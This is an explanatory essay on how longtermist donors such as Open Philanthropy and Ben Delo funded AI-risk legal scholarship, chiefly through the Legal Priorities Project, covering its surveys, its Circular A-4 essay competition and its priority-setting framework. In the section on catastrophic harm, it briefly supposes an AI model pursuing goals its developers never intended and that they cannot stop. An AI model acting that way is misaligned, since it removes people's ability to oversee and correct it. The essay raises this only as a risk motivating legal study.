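# How longtermist-funded organizations brought legal scholarship into AI safety

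## Law schools, longtermist donors and AI risk: the background

Since about 2017, a small group of donors has paid lawyers and law professors to study how artificial intelligence could cause very large harm and how law might prevent it. Most of the early money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The grants went first to law schools and then to the Legal Priorities Project (LPP), founded by researchers from Harvard and now called the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Law is an unusual field for such grants, because American law professors seldom need them to write.

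### How law professors choose their questions

US law professors draw a salary from their law school, teach a few courses a year and spend the remaining time writing on more or less any subject, whereas a chemist usually has to persuade a funding agency before running an experiment. Baer (2025), in *Taking Integrity Risks Seriously*, observes that the pressure to publish or win outside grants is often weaker in law than in other disciplines. Many legal scholars get research money only from their school's own budget, which covers a stipend, the library and some travel. That budget comes mostly from student tuition, as a William and Mary professor remarks on TaxProf Blog, and the tuition comes largely from federal loans.

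The articles appear in law reviews, journals that law students edit. *Citations, Justifications, and the Troubled State of Legal Scholarship* (Harrison and Mashburn, 2015) says that the second-year students who choose among the manuscripts cannot judge most of the arguments on the merits. They look instead at where the author studied and teaches, and they favor articles that other professors are likely to cite. Harrison and Mashburn write that the choice of subject rests "entirely on the whim of the researcher." They want the system reformed, and the phrase probably overstates the freedom of anyone without tenure. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog that law professors write, gives a milder account of choosing subjects mainly out of interest, but also because an early specialty in scientific evidence looked likely to lead to a teaching job.

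The traditional form of legal scholarship is doctrinal analysis. A scholar collects the statutes and decided cases on a point, works out what rule they add up to, tests the rule on new facts and argues for how the next court should decide. Because this work needs cases, it tends to address live disputes. *Against Ethics in Law* defends it as scholarship that nobody can fake, because the whole argument is on the page. But Harrison and Mashburn find that hiring and promotion reward proficiency with theory, and that an article can suffer for being too practical or too doctrinal. A young scholar therefore has some reason to take up a large and speculative subject, provided that senior colleagues recognize it as a subject for scholarship.

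Legal research depends less on outside funding than university research as a whole, but more on nonprofits. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Higher education R&D expenditures, by FY 2023 total, source of funds*, law accounts for $444 million of the $117.6 billion that US universities spent on research in fiscal year 2024, less than half of one percent. The universities themselves paid for 56 percent of the law research, compared with 26 percent across all fields, and the federal government paid for 10 percent, compared with 55. Nonprofit organizations paid for 16 percent ($72 million), nearly three times their share of research in general. They therefore spent more on legal research than the federal government did, although it outspent them almost ten to one across all fields. The survey probably misses much of the writing that professors do on an ordinary salary,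 so law's true dependence on outside funding must be lower. Gowder, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, calculates that spending on legal research grew by 352 percent between 2010 and 2024, the largest percentage growth of any field, though from a small base.

### What outside money can buy

Even if professors do not need the money, a grant can change what they write, partly because it can pay for things a law school's budget does not cover, such as a conference, a fellowship for someone who does not yet have a post, or a named center. A subject that has all of these starts to look like a field, and people who want careers are more likely to notice it.

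The best-documented case is law and economics, the study of legal rules by their costs, benefits and incentives. The John M. Olin Foundation, founded by a conservative industrialist, spent more than $68 million on it between 1977 and 2002, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*. The money went to scholars, conferences, books, graduate students, endowed chairs and new centers, mostly at elite schools, on the theory that lesser schools would copy them. Harrison and Mashburn estimate that the time US law professors spend on scholarship costs about $240 million a year in salaries (200 schools, 30 professors each, $160,000 per professor, a quarter of their time). Olin's average of under $3 million a year was a few percent of that at most, even after allowing for inflation.

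Accounts differ on how much donors accomplished by funding law and economics. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, presents the funding as a triumph. *Follow the Money* (Dewey 2026) tells much the same story but condemns it. It traces the funding networks alongside citation patterns and argues that the rise of law and economics was neither inevitable nor a matter of intellectual quality alone. *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines* (Gindis and Medema 2026) is more cautious about the donors' power. It argues that Manne, the law professor who organized the movement's early courses, would have failed without two conditions that no donor created: law schools already wanted social science in the curriculum, and the rival law and society movement had not gained a foothold. This account seems the most plausible. It also fits the modest sums involved, since a few million dollars a year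 can change a discipline that is already inclined to change, but hardly one that isn't.

The evidence is firmer for judges. From 1976 Manne ran a two-week, all-expenses-paid economics course for federal judges at a beachside hotel, with much of the money coming from business and conservative foundations. Almost half of federal judges attended. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) compares the same judges before and after the course. Afterwards they used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed harsher criminal sentences. The course was oversubscribed and took judges in order of application, which makes it less likely that they attended just as their views were already shifting, though Ash and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule this out. The study covers the teaching of judges, not research grants to professors,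 but it does show that donor-funded legal ideas can affect people's lives.

Donors who fund an academic field don't necessarily control its direction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Influence of the Olin Programs in Law and Economics* reports political scientist Steven Teles's observation that moderate liberals came to dominate law and economics as it entered the mainstream, which Olin had not intended.

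Funders of AI research knew this history. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) examines how earlier philanthropists built up young fields. Muehlhauser wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had begun funding work on AI risk two years earlier. He chose his cases, including the conservative legal movement, partly because they resembled AI-risk research. His main finding was that the obvious methods (workshops, fellowships, professorships, centers) have mostly been tried and often work.

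Muehlhauser examined bioethics most closely. American doctors had largely neglected medical ethics, and from the 1960s theologians and philosophers took up the subject, with help from the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations among others. When government commissions and court cases arrived in the 1970s and 1980s, these newcomers were the available experts, and they shaped early laws and rulings that still matter. A donor who expected legislation on AI would understandably find that encouraging. Muehlhauser also noted, as a warning, that advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology took their case to the public before they had done much technical work, disparaged scientists in neighboring fields, and may have stunted their own fields as a result.

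Law review readers have few ways to notice any of this. *Disclosure, Scholarly Ethics, and the Future of Law Reviews* cites a count finding that only 5.5 percent of law review articles published in 2008 acknowledged financial support, perhaps half of it from universities. Virtually no law review had a disclosure policy at the time. *Against Ethics in Law* argues that a doctrinal argument can be judged from its text, regardless of who paid for it. That is a fair answer to the concern that funders buy conclusions, but it doesn't address their influence on which subjects scholars choose, because nobody can inspect the articles a scholar did not write.

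### From future people to AI

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Neither idea is specific to AI, and several steps separate them from grants to law professors.

Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX and an early backer of LPP, set out the first steps of the argument in a public letter quoted in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (Karnofsky 2019). He argued that all lives have value, including future ones, and that if present trends continue, "our descendants could outnumber us millions to one." New technologies put that future at stake within the coming century, he argued, and people alive now can do something about it. If a project cuts the probability of extinction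 by *d*, and *N* people would live in the future if humanity survived, the project saves *d* × *N* lives in expectation. If *N* is a million times the present population and *d* is one in a million, the project saves as many lives in expectation as there are people on Earth today, which hardly any ordinary charity can match.

AI is one of the technologies in question. Coefficient Giving (2025), formerly Open Philanthropy, adds that philanthropists in particular should fund AI safety because competing companies will spend too little on it. A company that builds a more capable AI system gets the rewards quickly, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people. Economists apply the same standard reasoning to pollution, and someone with no interest in the distant future could accept it.

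The weak point is *d*, because there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate it. A number that small could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, or have the wrong sign, without anyone finding out. Coefficient Giving concedes a similar point. It finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates less informative for goals such as reducing the chance of a global catastrophe from bioterrorism, and relies more on qualitative comparison. Other critics would reject giving equal weight to people who do not yet exist, or doubt that anyone can influence events centuries away.

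The longtermist premise matters less for deciding whether to worry about AI at all than for choosing among its harms. A catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now, which is a reason to worry with or without the premise. But if extinction forfeits a million future lives for every present one, a small chance of it outweighs a great many certain injuries of the kind that courts already see, such as a biased loan decision.

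### Frontier models and catastrophic harm

The systems at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Statutes often try to define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

Catastrophic harm from an AI model means death or destruction on the scale of a war or a pandemic. Somebody might use a model to design a pathogen or disable a power grid, or a model acting on its own might pursue goals that its developers never intended, and they might be unable to stop it. Most such catastrophes would not be existential, since humanity would recover. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving judged that AI could pose unprecedented risks and that the window for putting technical and legal safeguards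 in place was narrow. The titles in Open Philanthropy's list of AI-risk grants suggest the kinds of work it wanted to fund: a dashboard of AI's biological capabilities, an initiative on export controls for AI chips, the research group Epoch AI ($4.1 million), and an AI governance program at Oxford ($5.4 million).

These harms have not happened, so there is no injured plaintiff and no line of decided cases, and lawyers who reason from past disputes have little to start from. Christoph Winter, LPP's founder, argued in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), that people rush to propose new rules for a technology before they check what existing law already covers. His example was the law of endangerment. A person who sets fire to a house may face extra punishment if somebody was inside, even if that person escapes unhurt. In some cases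 the law punishes the arsonist for the danger even if the house was empty, because the arsonist took the chance of putting someone at risk. Winter suggested that the same logic might already apply to developing a very powerful AI system without making sure that it will not go horribly wrong. It is unclear whether a court would agree, but the argument is recognizably legal scholarship.

### The donors

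Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017) and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has directed more than $4 billion to its causes, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists as global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community itself. Its longtermist program aimed to reduce global catastrophic risks, chiefly those from advanced AI and pandemics.

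Delo wanted to safeguard future generations. Effective Giving UK, a nonprofit that advises wealthy donors and later renamed itself Longview Philanthropy, helped him choose that priority. On its advice, he funded LPP's first two rounds. He also agreed to start by giving Open Philanthropy about $5 million a year for its longtermist grants. Open Philanthropy dropped that plan after Delo faced legal charges, and Karnofsky's announcement now carries a note that Open Philanthropy never received any money from him. Delo and Open Philanthropy should therefore count as separate funders with similar aims.

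Later tax filings don't show who supplied most of LPP's grant money, or which risks those donors hoped to reduce. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a compilation from US tax filings, lists about $5.5 million in grants to LPP's legal entity between 2021 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $75,000. Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity that houses effective altruism projects, gave $135,000, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from powerful technologies, gave $15,000. But $5.0 million, about nine-tenths of the total, came through the National Philanthropic Trust, and another $245,000 came through Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants while the sponsoring charity is listed as the giver.

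### Neglected problems or a narrower agenda

The organization's case for funding is that setting priorities among legal questions is both important and neglected, as Winter, Schuett and colleagues argue in *Legal Priorities Research*. The claim of neglect is plausible, since legal scholars tend to follow their own interests and student editors choose much of what law reviews publish. In the 2021 interview, Winter also cited a survey of legal academics. On average, they thought people living a century or more from now should have roughly the protection that people have today, and that the law currently gave them about a third of it. These answers deserve some caution, because the same respondents rated environmental law as better able to protect future people than law as a whole, which makes little sense, as Winter himself pointed out. But if the survey is even roughly right, professors saw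 a gap in the law that few of them were writing about.

Dewey's history of law and economics suggests a less comfortable reading, in which a few donors with a definite worldview decide what counts as an important legal question and other scholars take up the questions that fellowships fund. The money may have brought law to problems it had neglected, narrowed the range of problems that legal scholars studied, or both. The effect depends largely on who took the grants, because a grant displaces other scholarship when a tenured professor turns from consumer privacy to human extinction, but not when it goes to a graduate who would otherwise have joined a law firm.

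## The Legal Priorities Project from 2018 to 2022

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) grew out of the effective altruism student group at Harvard Law School. When its founders announced the project publicly in August 2020, they dated the idea to the fall of 2018. LPP's review of 2022 dates its inception to late 2019, and LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* says the founders met and launched the project at Harvard in 2019. The earliest date probably refers to the idea and the later ones to the founding of the organization.

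Christoph Winter, who taught law at ITAM in Mexico and was a visiting scholar in psychology at Harvard, started the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) with Eric Martínez. Cullen O'Keefe, a Harvard law graduate who later worked at OpenAI, and Jonas Schuett helped them. (LawAI now lists Jonas Freund in place of Schuett, apparently the same person.) By the time they announced the project, they had raised two rounds of funding from Ben Delo, registered a charity, taught a seminar at Harvard Law School and run a summer research fellowship. They were also considering founding a center at a leading American or British law school within two years, but LPP stayed independent. It planned to study four subjects: AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of institutions. Its 2021 research agenda explained how it chose among questions.

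### People and money in 2022

LPP was still small in 2022, with a core team of 6.1 full-time-equivalent staff, 3.6 of whom did research. It spent about $1.1 million and raised about $1.3 million. Since its inception it had applied for 14 grants. Funders had paid ten in full and three in part, and had yet to decide on the last. The lack of outright rejections suggests that LPP applied mainly to funders who already shared its aims. LPP acknowledged that it relied on large effective altruism grantmakers and wanted a wider range of donors, though it expected its work on neglected topics to make them hard to find. Two of its five board members, O'Keefe and Jade Leung, worked at OpenAI, a company that any serious law on advanced AI would affect.

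The researchers had seven peer-reviewed papers accepted that year, two in journals and five as book chapters. LPP judged its output to be much higher than that of typical legal research groups of its size, but it based the comparison on its own experience and gave no figures for other groups.

LPP's largest program for newcomers was the Summer Institute, a week in Oxford for law and policy students and recent graduates. It drew 473 applicants for 35 places, including 200 from what LPP considered the world's top 20 law schools. LPP designed the week for people with little exposure to its ideas. About 85 percent of applicants knew little or nothing about longtermism, but only 40 percent of attendees did. By these figures, about 30 percent of the applicants who already knew the ideas got a place, compared with about 3.5 percent of the rest. The institute seems to have served more to find and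 keep sympathetic lawyers than to introduce newcomers to longtermism. Four months later, one participant reported turning down a job at a corporate law firm to look for policy work.

LPP had much less success with established scholars. It advertised four senior research positions in early 2022 and received 79 applications, including 38 from full, associate or assistant professors (or their British and Australian equivalents). It hired one person, Matthijs Maas. LPP wrote that many of the others were highly qualified, but that most were too new to its priorities. This hiring standard was part of the reason LPP's money drew few senior academics away from other subjects in these years.

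### Legal longtermism

Several LPP researchers were trying to establish a position called legal longtermism. In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?*, Martínez and Winter (2022) use the name for any view that the law should protect people who will live in the far future. To act on such a view, a lawyer must also believe that present law protects future people too little and that a legal rule made now can predictably help them.

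The first of these beliefs is easy to support. To sue in an American federal court, a plaintiff generally has to show an actual or imminent injury, which someone who will be born in 2150 can't do. Regulators also discount benefits more the later they arrive, and the standard federal rates have long been 3 and 7 percent a year. At 3 percent, a benefit worth $1 million a century from now counts as about $52,000 today, and at 7 percent as about $1,150.

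*In Dubio Pro Futura*, published on Verfassungsblog in 2022, proposes that where the law allows several acceptable answers, judges should pick the one most favorable to the future of humanity. Winter was inclined to look to the courts because future people cannot vote, and courts are supposed to protect those who lose out in elections. Constitutions have a mixed record. In the Hear This Idea interview, he discussed a count of 81 constitutions that protect future generations, but Nigeria and South Sudan never created the funds for future people that their constitutions called for. His best guess was that future people do better where courts extend living people's environmental rights to them, as in Germany and Brazil.

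A reader who commented under Martínez and Winter's article thought the whole project was mistaken. The reader argued that law looks backward, because a judge has to piece together how an event came about, and that a legislature that can't say what would violate a duty to secure the future can only write a mission statement. This objection is strong against broad constitutional clauses but much weaker against a specific rule, such as a ban on a dangerous kind of experiment, which a court can enforce without forming a view about the distant future.

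### The survey of legal academics

Martínez and Winter wanted to know whether legal scholars already agreed with them, so they surveyed 516 at leading universities in the English-speaking world. Riley Harris, who summarized the study for the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 88.6 percent were professors and 80.4 percent were at least somewhat liberal. Most lived in Europe, Oceania or the Americas.

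In the central questions, respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups and how much it should. The groups included people alive now, people living up to 25 years ahead, 25 to 100 years ahead and more than 100 years ahead, as well as animals, the environment, AI and people abroad. For people more than a century ahead, desired protection was three times the perceived level, a wider gap than for any other group. Respondents rejected the steep discount on future people that they saw in current law, but they still wanted present people to have more protection. They therefore did not endorse the equal weighting of present and future lives on which Delo and many other longtermists rely.

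Martínez and Winter also asked what law can achieve. Of their respondents, 74.5 percent agreed that feasible, predictable legal mechanisms exist for influencing the world at least 100 years from now, and 40.9 percent agreed for at least 1,000 years. More than two-thirds saw some legal basis, in at least some cases, for people living within the next century to sue, and more than half saw one for people living later, though no court had ever allowed either. Respondents had the most confidence in environmental and constitutional law. Among constitutional measures, they slightly preferred giving future generations explicit standing to sue and reserving 1 percent of national income for protection against existential risks. 84 percent thought law could help with climate change but only 56 percent with AI, the lowest figure for any risk in the survey, though LPP still turned mainly to AI in 2023.

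These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Harris gives no response rate, and neither do Martínez and Winter in their own article, so readers cannot tell whether the 516 respondents resemble the colleagues who ignored the invitation. Professors who care about future generations are presumably more likely to fill in a questionnaire about them. The rating questions also did not require trade-offs. Respondents wanted more protection for present people too and were not asked what they would give up for it, whereas a legislature that spends money on the year 2150 has less to spend on hospitals now.

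The odd result for environmental law also casts doubt on the answers about what law can achieve. Some 55 percent thought environmental law could help people in the very distant future, compared with 41 percent for law in general. Winter suspected the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more likely than a general claim that includes it. Whatever the cause, a change of wording moved the result by some 14 percentage points. Law professors also have no special skill at predicting effects a century away. The two authors acknowledged this and suggested asking practiced forecasters the same questions.

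The finding that survives is fairly modest but still useful to LPP. Several hundred legal academics were willing to say that the law neglects future people, and did not dismiss the question as absurd. The findings also reached lawyers outside the effective altruism movement when a commentator in the Environmental Law Institute's *Protecting Future Generations* used them to discuss legal action on climate change.

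### Lay opinion and the meaning of "existential risk"

Martínez and Winter put the same rating questions to more than 1,000 American adults who were not legal experts. These respondents, too, wanted far more protection for people in the far future than they thought the law gave, and conservatives and liberals showed the same broad pattern. Martínez and Winter called legal longtermism "a democratic mandate." That goes too far, for much the same reason as before: people who approve of an aim in the abstract may vote against the sacrifices it requires. Their 2023 book chapter, *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations*, developed the case further and disputed the assumption that most people find longtermist principles unintuitive.

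Another of their studies examined how people ordinarily understand the term "existential risk." Judges tend to give the words of a statute their ordinary meaning, so if a legislature used the term, courts could apply it to things the legislators never had in mind. Lawyers usually investigate ordinary meaning after a dispute has begun. Martínez and Winter proposed asking people, before anyone drafts the law, what they take the words to cover. The answers might help a drafter decide, for instance, whether to list examples, set a minimum level of harm or state expressly that unlikely disasters count. This is a small, practical contribution that does not require anyone to accept longtermism.

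### The cost-benefit competition

In 2022 LPP also tried to influence the US government directly. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has had to approve every significant federal regulation since 1981, after reviewing its cost-benefit analysis. This analysis compares the rule's expected benefits and costs, in dollars where possible. Agencies follow guidance called Circular A-4, which offered little help with disasters whose probability nobody can estimate well. In January 2021 President Biden ordered a review of the process and asked for ways to promote the interests of future generations.

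LPP saw an opportunity because changing this one document would affect a large share of federal rules, and it expected any change to last. Its announcement said the circular was last amended in 2011, but *Guidance Is Not Enough* dates the previous version to 2003, which makes the document look even more durable. LPP offered up to $72,500, including a first prize of $30,000, for essays with draft regulatory text. It discouraged entrants from arguing about the general discount rate because many economists had already done so.

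The money came from the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) disclosed that the fund acted on the recommendation of O'Keefe and an anonymous person. O'Keefe had helped found LPP and sat on its board by the end of the year. These ties created an obvious conflict of interest, even if the competition was a good idea.

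The judging was more careful. Two law professors and a retired economist from the White House review office read anonymous entries, and LPP's staff took no part. Six entries won prizes, according to LPP's *Announcing the Winners of LPP's Writing Competition*. Second prizes went to Daniel Farber and Michael Livermore, both established professors of environmental and administrative law, so the competition attracted the kind of scholar LPP had struggled to hire. The first prize went to Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who had been an LPP summer fellow in 2021.

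In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) proposed a set of non-binding principles, an amendment to Circular A-4, and an executive order under which agencies would report each year on the catastrophic risks in their field. He defined catastrophic risks as threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. Most of the essay argues that agencies should estimate the probabilities of these threats and compare costs with benefits, as they do for ordinary rules. Many environmental lawyers instead favor the precautionary principle, which calls for firm action against an extreme danger even if nobody knows how likely it is.

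His main complaint about the precautionary principle is that it gives no usable answer. Suppose a new heart drug will probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001 percent chance that the trials missed a serious defect that would injure millions. A regulator who always avoids the worst possible outcome has to reject the drug and, by the same reasoning, almost every other drug. Often either choice could lead to catastrophe. Research on new pathogens might start a pandemic or provide the means to stop one, and the principle gives a regulator no way to choose which danger to guard against.

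Defenders of the principle reply that some events have no meaningful probability. Phillips-Robins answers that officials have to choose anyway, and that any choice, including doing nothing, implies a judgment about how likely the disaster is. He argues that it is better to state the number and try to improve it. This is only half convincing, because even if a decision implies a probability, that number isn't evidence about the world, and writing it down can make a guess look like a measurement.

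He knew that the numbers can mislead. One difficulty is fat tails, where extreme outcomes are much more common than a bell curve would predict. He cites an estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has a 90 percent chance of warming the planet by two to five degrees and about a 5 percent chance of warming it more. Warming of more than about six degrees is very unlikely on a bell curve, but on a fat-tailed curve the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1 percent. Most of the expected damage may come from these extremes, which scientists understand least. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that with a fat enough tail, standard assumptions can make the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should spend nearly all its income on prevention. Capping the loss at the value of human survival makes it finite, but the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst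 sets the cap.

The other difficulty is fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. Phillips-Robins quotes a minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. By that estimate, a program that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth $600 million, and one that cuts it by one in a hundred million is worth $6 million. An agency could find hardly any evidence to show which of these programs it had. He proposes starting from what similar programs have achieved and giving a speculative estimate less weight the more uncertain it is, so that a claim to save billions of lives may deserve less credence than a claim to save ten. He would also require a plausible argument in words alongside the calculation. That is sensible, but decisions about the unfamiliar risks that LPP worried about most would then depend a good deal on what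 officials find plausible.

None of this depends on longtermism. In a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base their catastrophe policy on longtermism, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive. They find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention than governments do.

The White House budget office published a draft of the new circular in April 2023. It included a footnote encouraging analysts to consider whether a rule involving catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. LawAI welcomed the footnote in its comments and asked for more, including a minimum time frame for every analysis and a discount rate of zero for some irreversible harms. It is unclear whether the competition influenced the footnote. LPP had already listed the competition among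 its possible mistakes of 2022, because timing and coordination problems might have reduced its effect. The budget office issued the final circular in November 2023. LPP had hoped it would last, but in January 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed the office to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version.

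## Importance, neglectedness and tractability as a way to choose legal questions

LPP took its method for choosing legal questions from effective altruism, where donors use it to compare causes as different as malaria and nuclear war. They estimate how much good solving a problem would do (importance), how little work others already do on it (neglectedness) and how much progress more work would bring (tractability). Holden Karnofsky devised the framework around 2013 for the project that became Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist grantmaker.

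### How the terms cancel

80,000 Hours, an effective altruism group that gives career advice, later published a version for use with numbers. An essay on the method, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, restates its definitions, in which each factor is a ratio:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
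- neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the factors gives the good done per extra dollar. The share of the problem solved is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability, so it cancels. The proportional increase in resources also cancels, between tractability and neglectedness. Neglectedness depends only on the size of the field. A $100,000 grant doubles the resources of a field that spends $100,000 a year, but adds 0.1% to those of a field that spends $100 million.

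The framework's arithmetic can't be wrong. The framework is useful because it breaks up a question that hardly anyone can answer directly, but the estimator has to keep importance, neglectedness and tractability separate. Someone who rates a problem as intractable because hundreds of able lawyers already work on it, and then marks it down again for being crowded, has counted the same fact twice.

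Crowding matters because people who use the framework usually assume that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. A 1 percent increase then always achieves the same amount, but it costs more in a larger field. On this assumption, the essay argues, tractability rarely differs by more than a hundredfold between problems, while importance can easily differ three-hundredfold. By a rough calculation, a field that spends $1 million a year would be spending $134 trillion after 27 doublings, which is more than the world economy produces. So if money can solve a problem at all, each doubling must solve at least a few percent of it on average. The essay allows for exceptions, including problems that nobody has a feasible plan to solve.

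### The 2021 agenda

Winter and nine co-authors published LPP's research agenda in 2021. It first argues for setting priorities in legal research and explains its philosophical assumptions and method, then goes through possible subjects one by one. The agenda had some readers outside the movement. The National Academies' *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023), a briefing packet for a webinar, reprints the introduction and the chapters on AI and synthetic biology.

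The agenda has four focus areas: AI, synthetic biology, institutional design and "meta-research." Meta-research covers the problems that lawyers in particular face when setting priorities, such as whether to work on national, international or comparative law. It replaced extreme climate change, one of the four subjects LPP announced in 2020, although Daniel Bertram wrote a climate chapter for the agenda in 2022. Two more subjects, space governance and animal law, also met the agenda's criteria, but LPP held them back because it wanted more research before comparing them with the rest. Typical questions in these fields were how property rights should apply to resources in space and which animal cruelty laws would prevent the most suffering.

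In the AI chapter, the authors apply all three criteria to their subject. For importance, they cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 10 percent, and 80,000 Hours, which puts the chance of a serious catastrophe between 1 and 10 percent. They advise readers not to put much weight on the exact figures. For neglectedness, they say there is "surprisingly little legal research" on AI's long-term implications, and a footnote lists eight exceptions. O'Keefe, one of the agenda's authors, wrote or co-wrote four of them. For tractability, they mostly offer open questions, such as whether law could slow development until AI systems meet safety standards, whether existing criminal laws already punish someone who raises the risk of a catastrophic accident, and whether strict supervision of developers would violate civil liberties. These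 are good research questions, but they don't show how much the answers would help.

Condon, Winter and Schuett set out the criteria in more detail in a discussion paper, *Legal Research Priorities in Climate Change*. They begin with the three factors, then ask whether research on a subject could affect the far future by reducing the risk of extinction, changing humanity's long-term course or speeding up progress. They add ten secondary criteria, such as whether a question leads to concrete solutions or matters in several fields of law and more than one country. To measure neglect, they suggest counting articles, specialized journals, books, law school courses and researchers, and checking which parts of the world these come from. They report that most legal research on climate change dates from the past ten years, that very little of it compares countries, and that tax lawyers have hardly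 studied the subject except for carbon and fuel taxes.

The checklist is probably most useful for finding gaps of this kind, and much less useful for ranking subjects. Climate law passes every test in the paper, but Condon and colleagues give no scores for comparing it with AI or pandemics. Some of the criteria hardly exclude anything. For example, high uncertainty favors exploratory questions and high urgency favors concrete ones, so a subject with both, such as climate change, calls for both kinds.

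In practice LPP decided by long discussion. *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss 2024) describes 59 online LPP meetings that Bliss observed over five months in 2021 and 2022. Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, came to share many of LPP's concerns and later spent a year at LPP as a senior research fellow, so his account is friendly, though detailed. Early in his study LPP concentrated on engineered pandemics, partly because lawsuits seemed like a usable way to act against unsafe laboratories. Its staff thought AI was important and neglected but harder to do anything about. They moved toward AI as legal and political opportunities appeared.

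After choosing a cause, they worked backward from a final goal. In one internal document, they set the goal that "humanity's long-term potential is safeguarded" but acknowledged that this was "far too vague to guide our decision-making." They therefore identified the steps that would have to come earlier, such as getting policymakers to know and value the research and, before that, building good relations with groups already in touch with those policymakers. Staff also compared each project with doing nothing. When the United Nations was preparing a Declaration on Future Generations, staff debated at length whether their comments would change it and what else they could do with the same hours.

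In its review of 2022, the Legal Priorities Project listed as one of its problems that strategy discussions had lasted several months and sometimes left staff unsure how their own goals fitted the organization's. By contrast, public-interest lawyers generally have no formal process for choosing among objectives, according to earlier research cited by Bliss.

### The Most Important Case Hypothesis

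The same review added a way to compare laws, LPP's Most Important Case Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, most of a law's net effect on society may depend on how well it handles a few extremely important cases rather than the average case. A "case" here is any situation in which the law makes a difference, whether or not anyone goes to court.

Suppose a liability law for AI developers adds $10,000 in costs to each of 1,000 ordinary disputes a year, or $10 million, but also cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 100,000, which is worth $100 million. A legislator who looked only at the ordinary disputes would reject a law whose benefits are ten times its costs. If the law instead cuts the chance by one in ten million, the benefit is only $1 million, and the ordinary disputes should decide the matter. The hypothesis is that cases involving extreme risks usually resemble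 the first example. LPP called its definition tentative and accepted that the idea might fail.

To find out which figures are right, LPP proposed asking forecasters to estimate the chance of a particular disaster with and without the law. But forecasters learn by seeing how their predictions turn out, which they can't do with predictions about human extinction. They might do better at predicting intermediate events, such as whether a regulator will use a new power within two years.

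One of those events is a judge's interpretation of the statute. The earlier survey on "existential risk" tested how ordinary people understand the term, and LPP now planned to test judges. Martínez, Winter and Piotr Bystranowski designed experiments in which groups of real judges would decide the same cases, about pandemics, AI or climate change, under different laws. If the groups ruled differently, a drafter would learn which law worked better before a legislature enacted it. The experiments would also measure how readily judges intervene against the executive when a catastrophe threatens. This is the most practical of the 2022 ideas because it gives results within months. But a judge answering a questionnaire hears no opposing lawyers and faces no appeal, and might rule differently in a real dispute. LPP expected to spend most of its research time on fairly traditional legal analysis.

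In a footnote to the review, LPP said it wanted to judge laws by a longtermist cost-benefit analysis, without the usual discounting of future benefits, but left open which method would best persuade others. It cited Shulman and Thornley's advice to rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis for that purpose. An organization could then choose a law for one reason and publicly defend it for another. That would be hard to reconcile with Winter's advice, in his Hear This Idea interview, that scholars should be explicit about how they prioritize and what they assume.

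### Copyright or licensing: an example with invented numbers

Suppose a donor has $100,000 to spend on one of two legal questions. One is whether AI developers infringe copyright when they train models on books and pictures without permission. The other is how far the US Constitution allows governments to require developers to get a license before releasing a model. The numbers that follow are invented.

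In both fields, a 1 percent increase in resources would settle 0.2 percent of the question. Courts are already hearing copyright cases and could use research on copyright at once. Research on licensing is useful only if a legislature takes up the issue. The donor thinks there is a 50 percent chance of that, which halves the tractability of the licensing question to 0.1 percent. The last column shows the licensing question for a donor who puts the chance at 2.5 percent.

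| Invented estimates | Copyright | Licensing, 50% chance of legislation | Licensing, 2.5% chance of legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done by settling the whole question | 100 points | 400 points | 400 points |
| Share settled per 1% more resources | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Present yearly spending | $20 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Increase from an extra $100,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
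| Good done by the extra $100,000 | 0.1 points | 1 point | 0.05 points |

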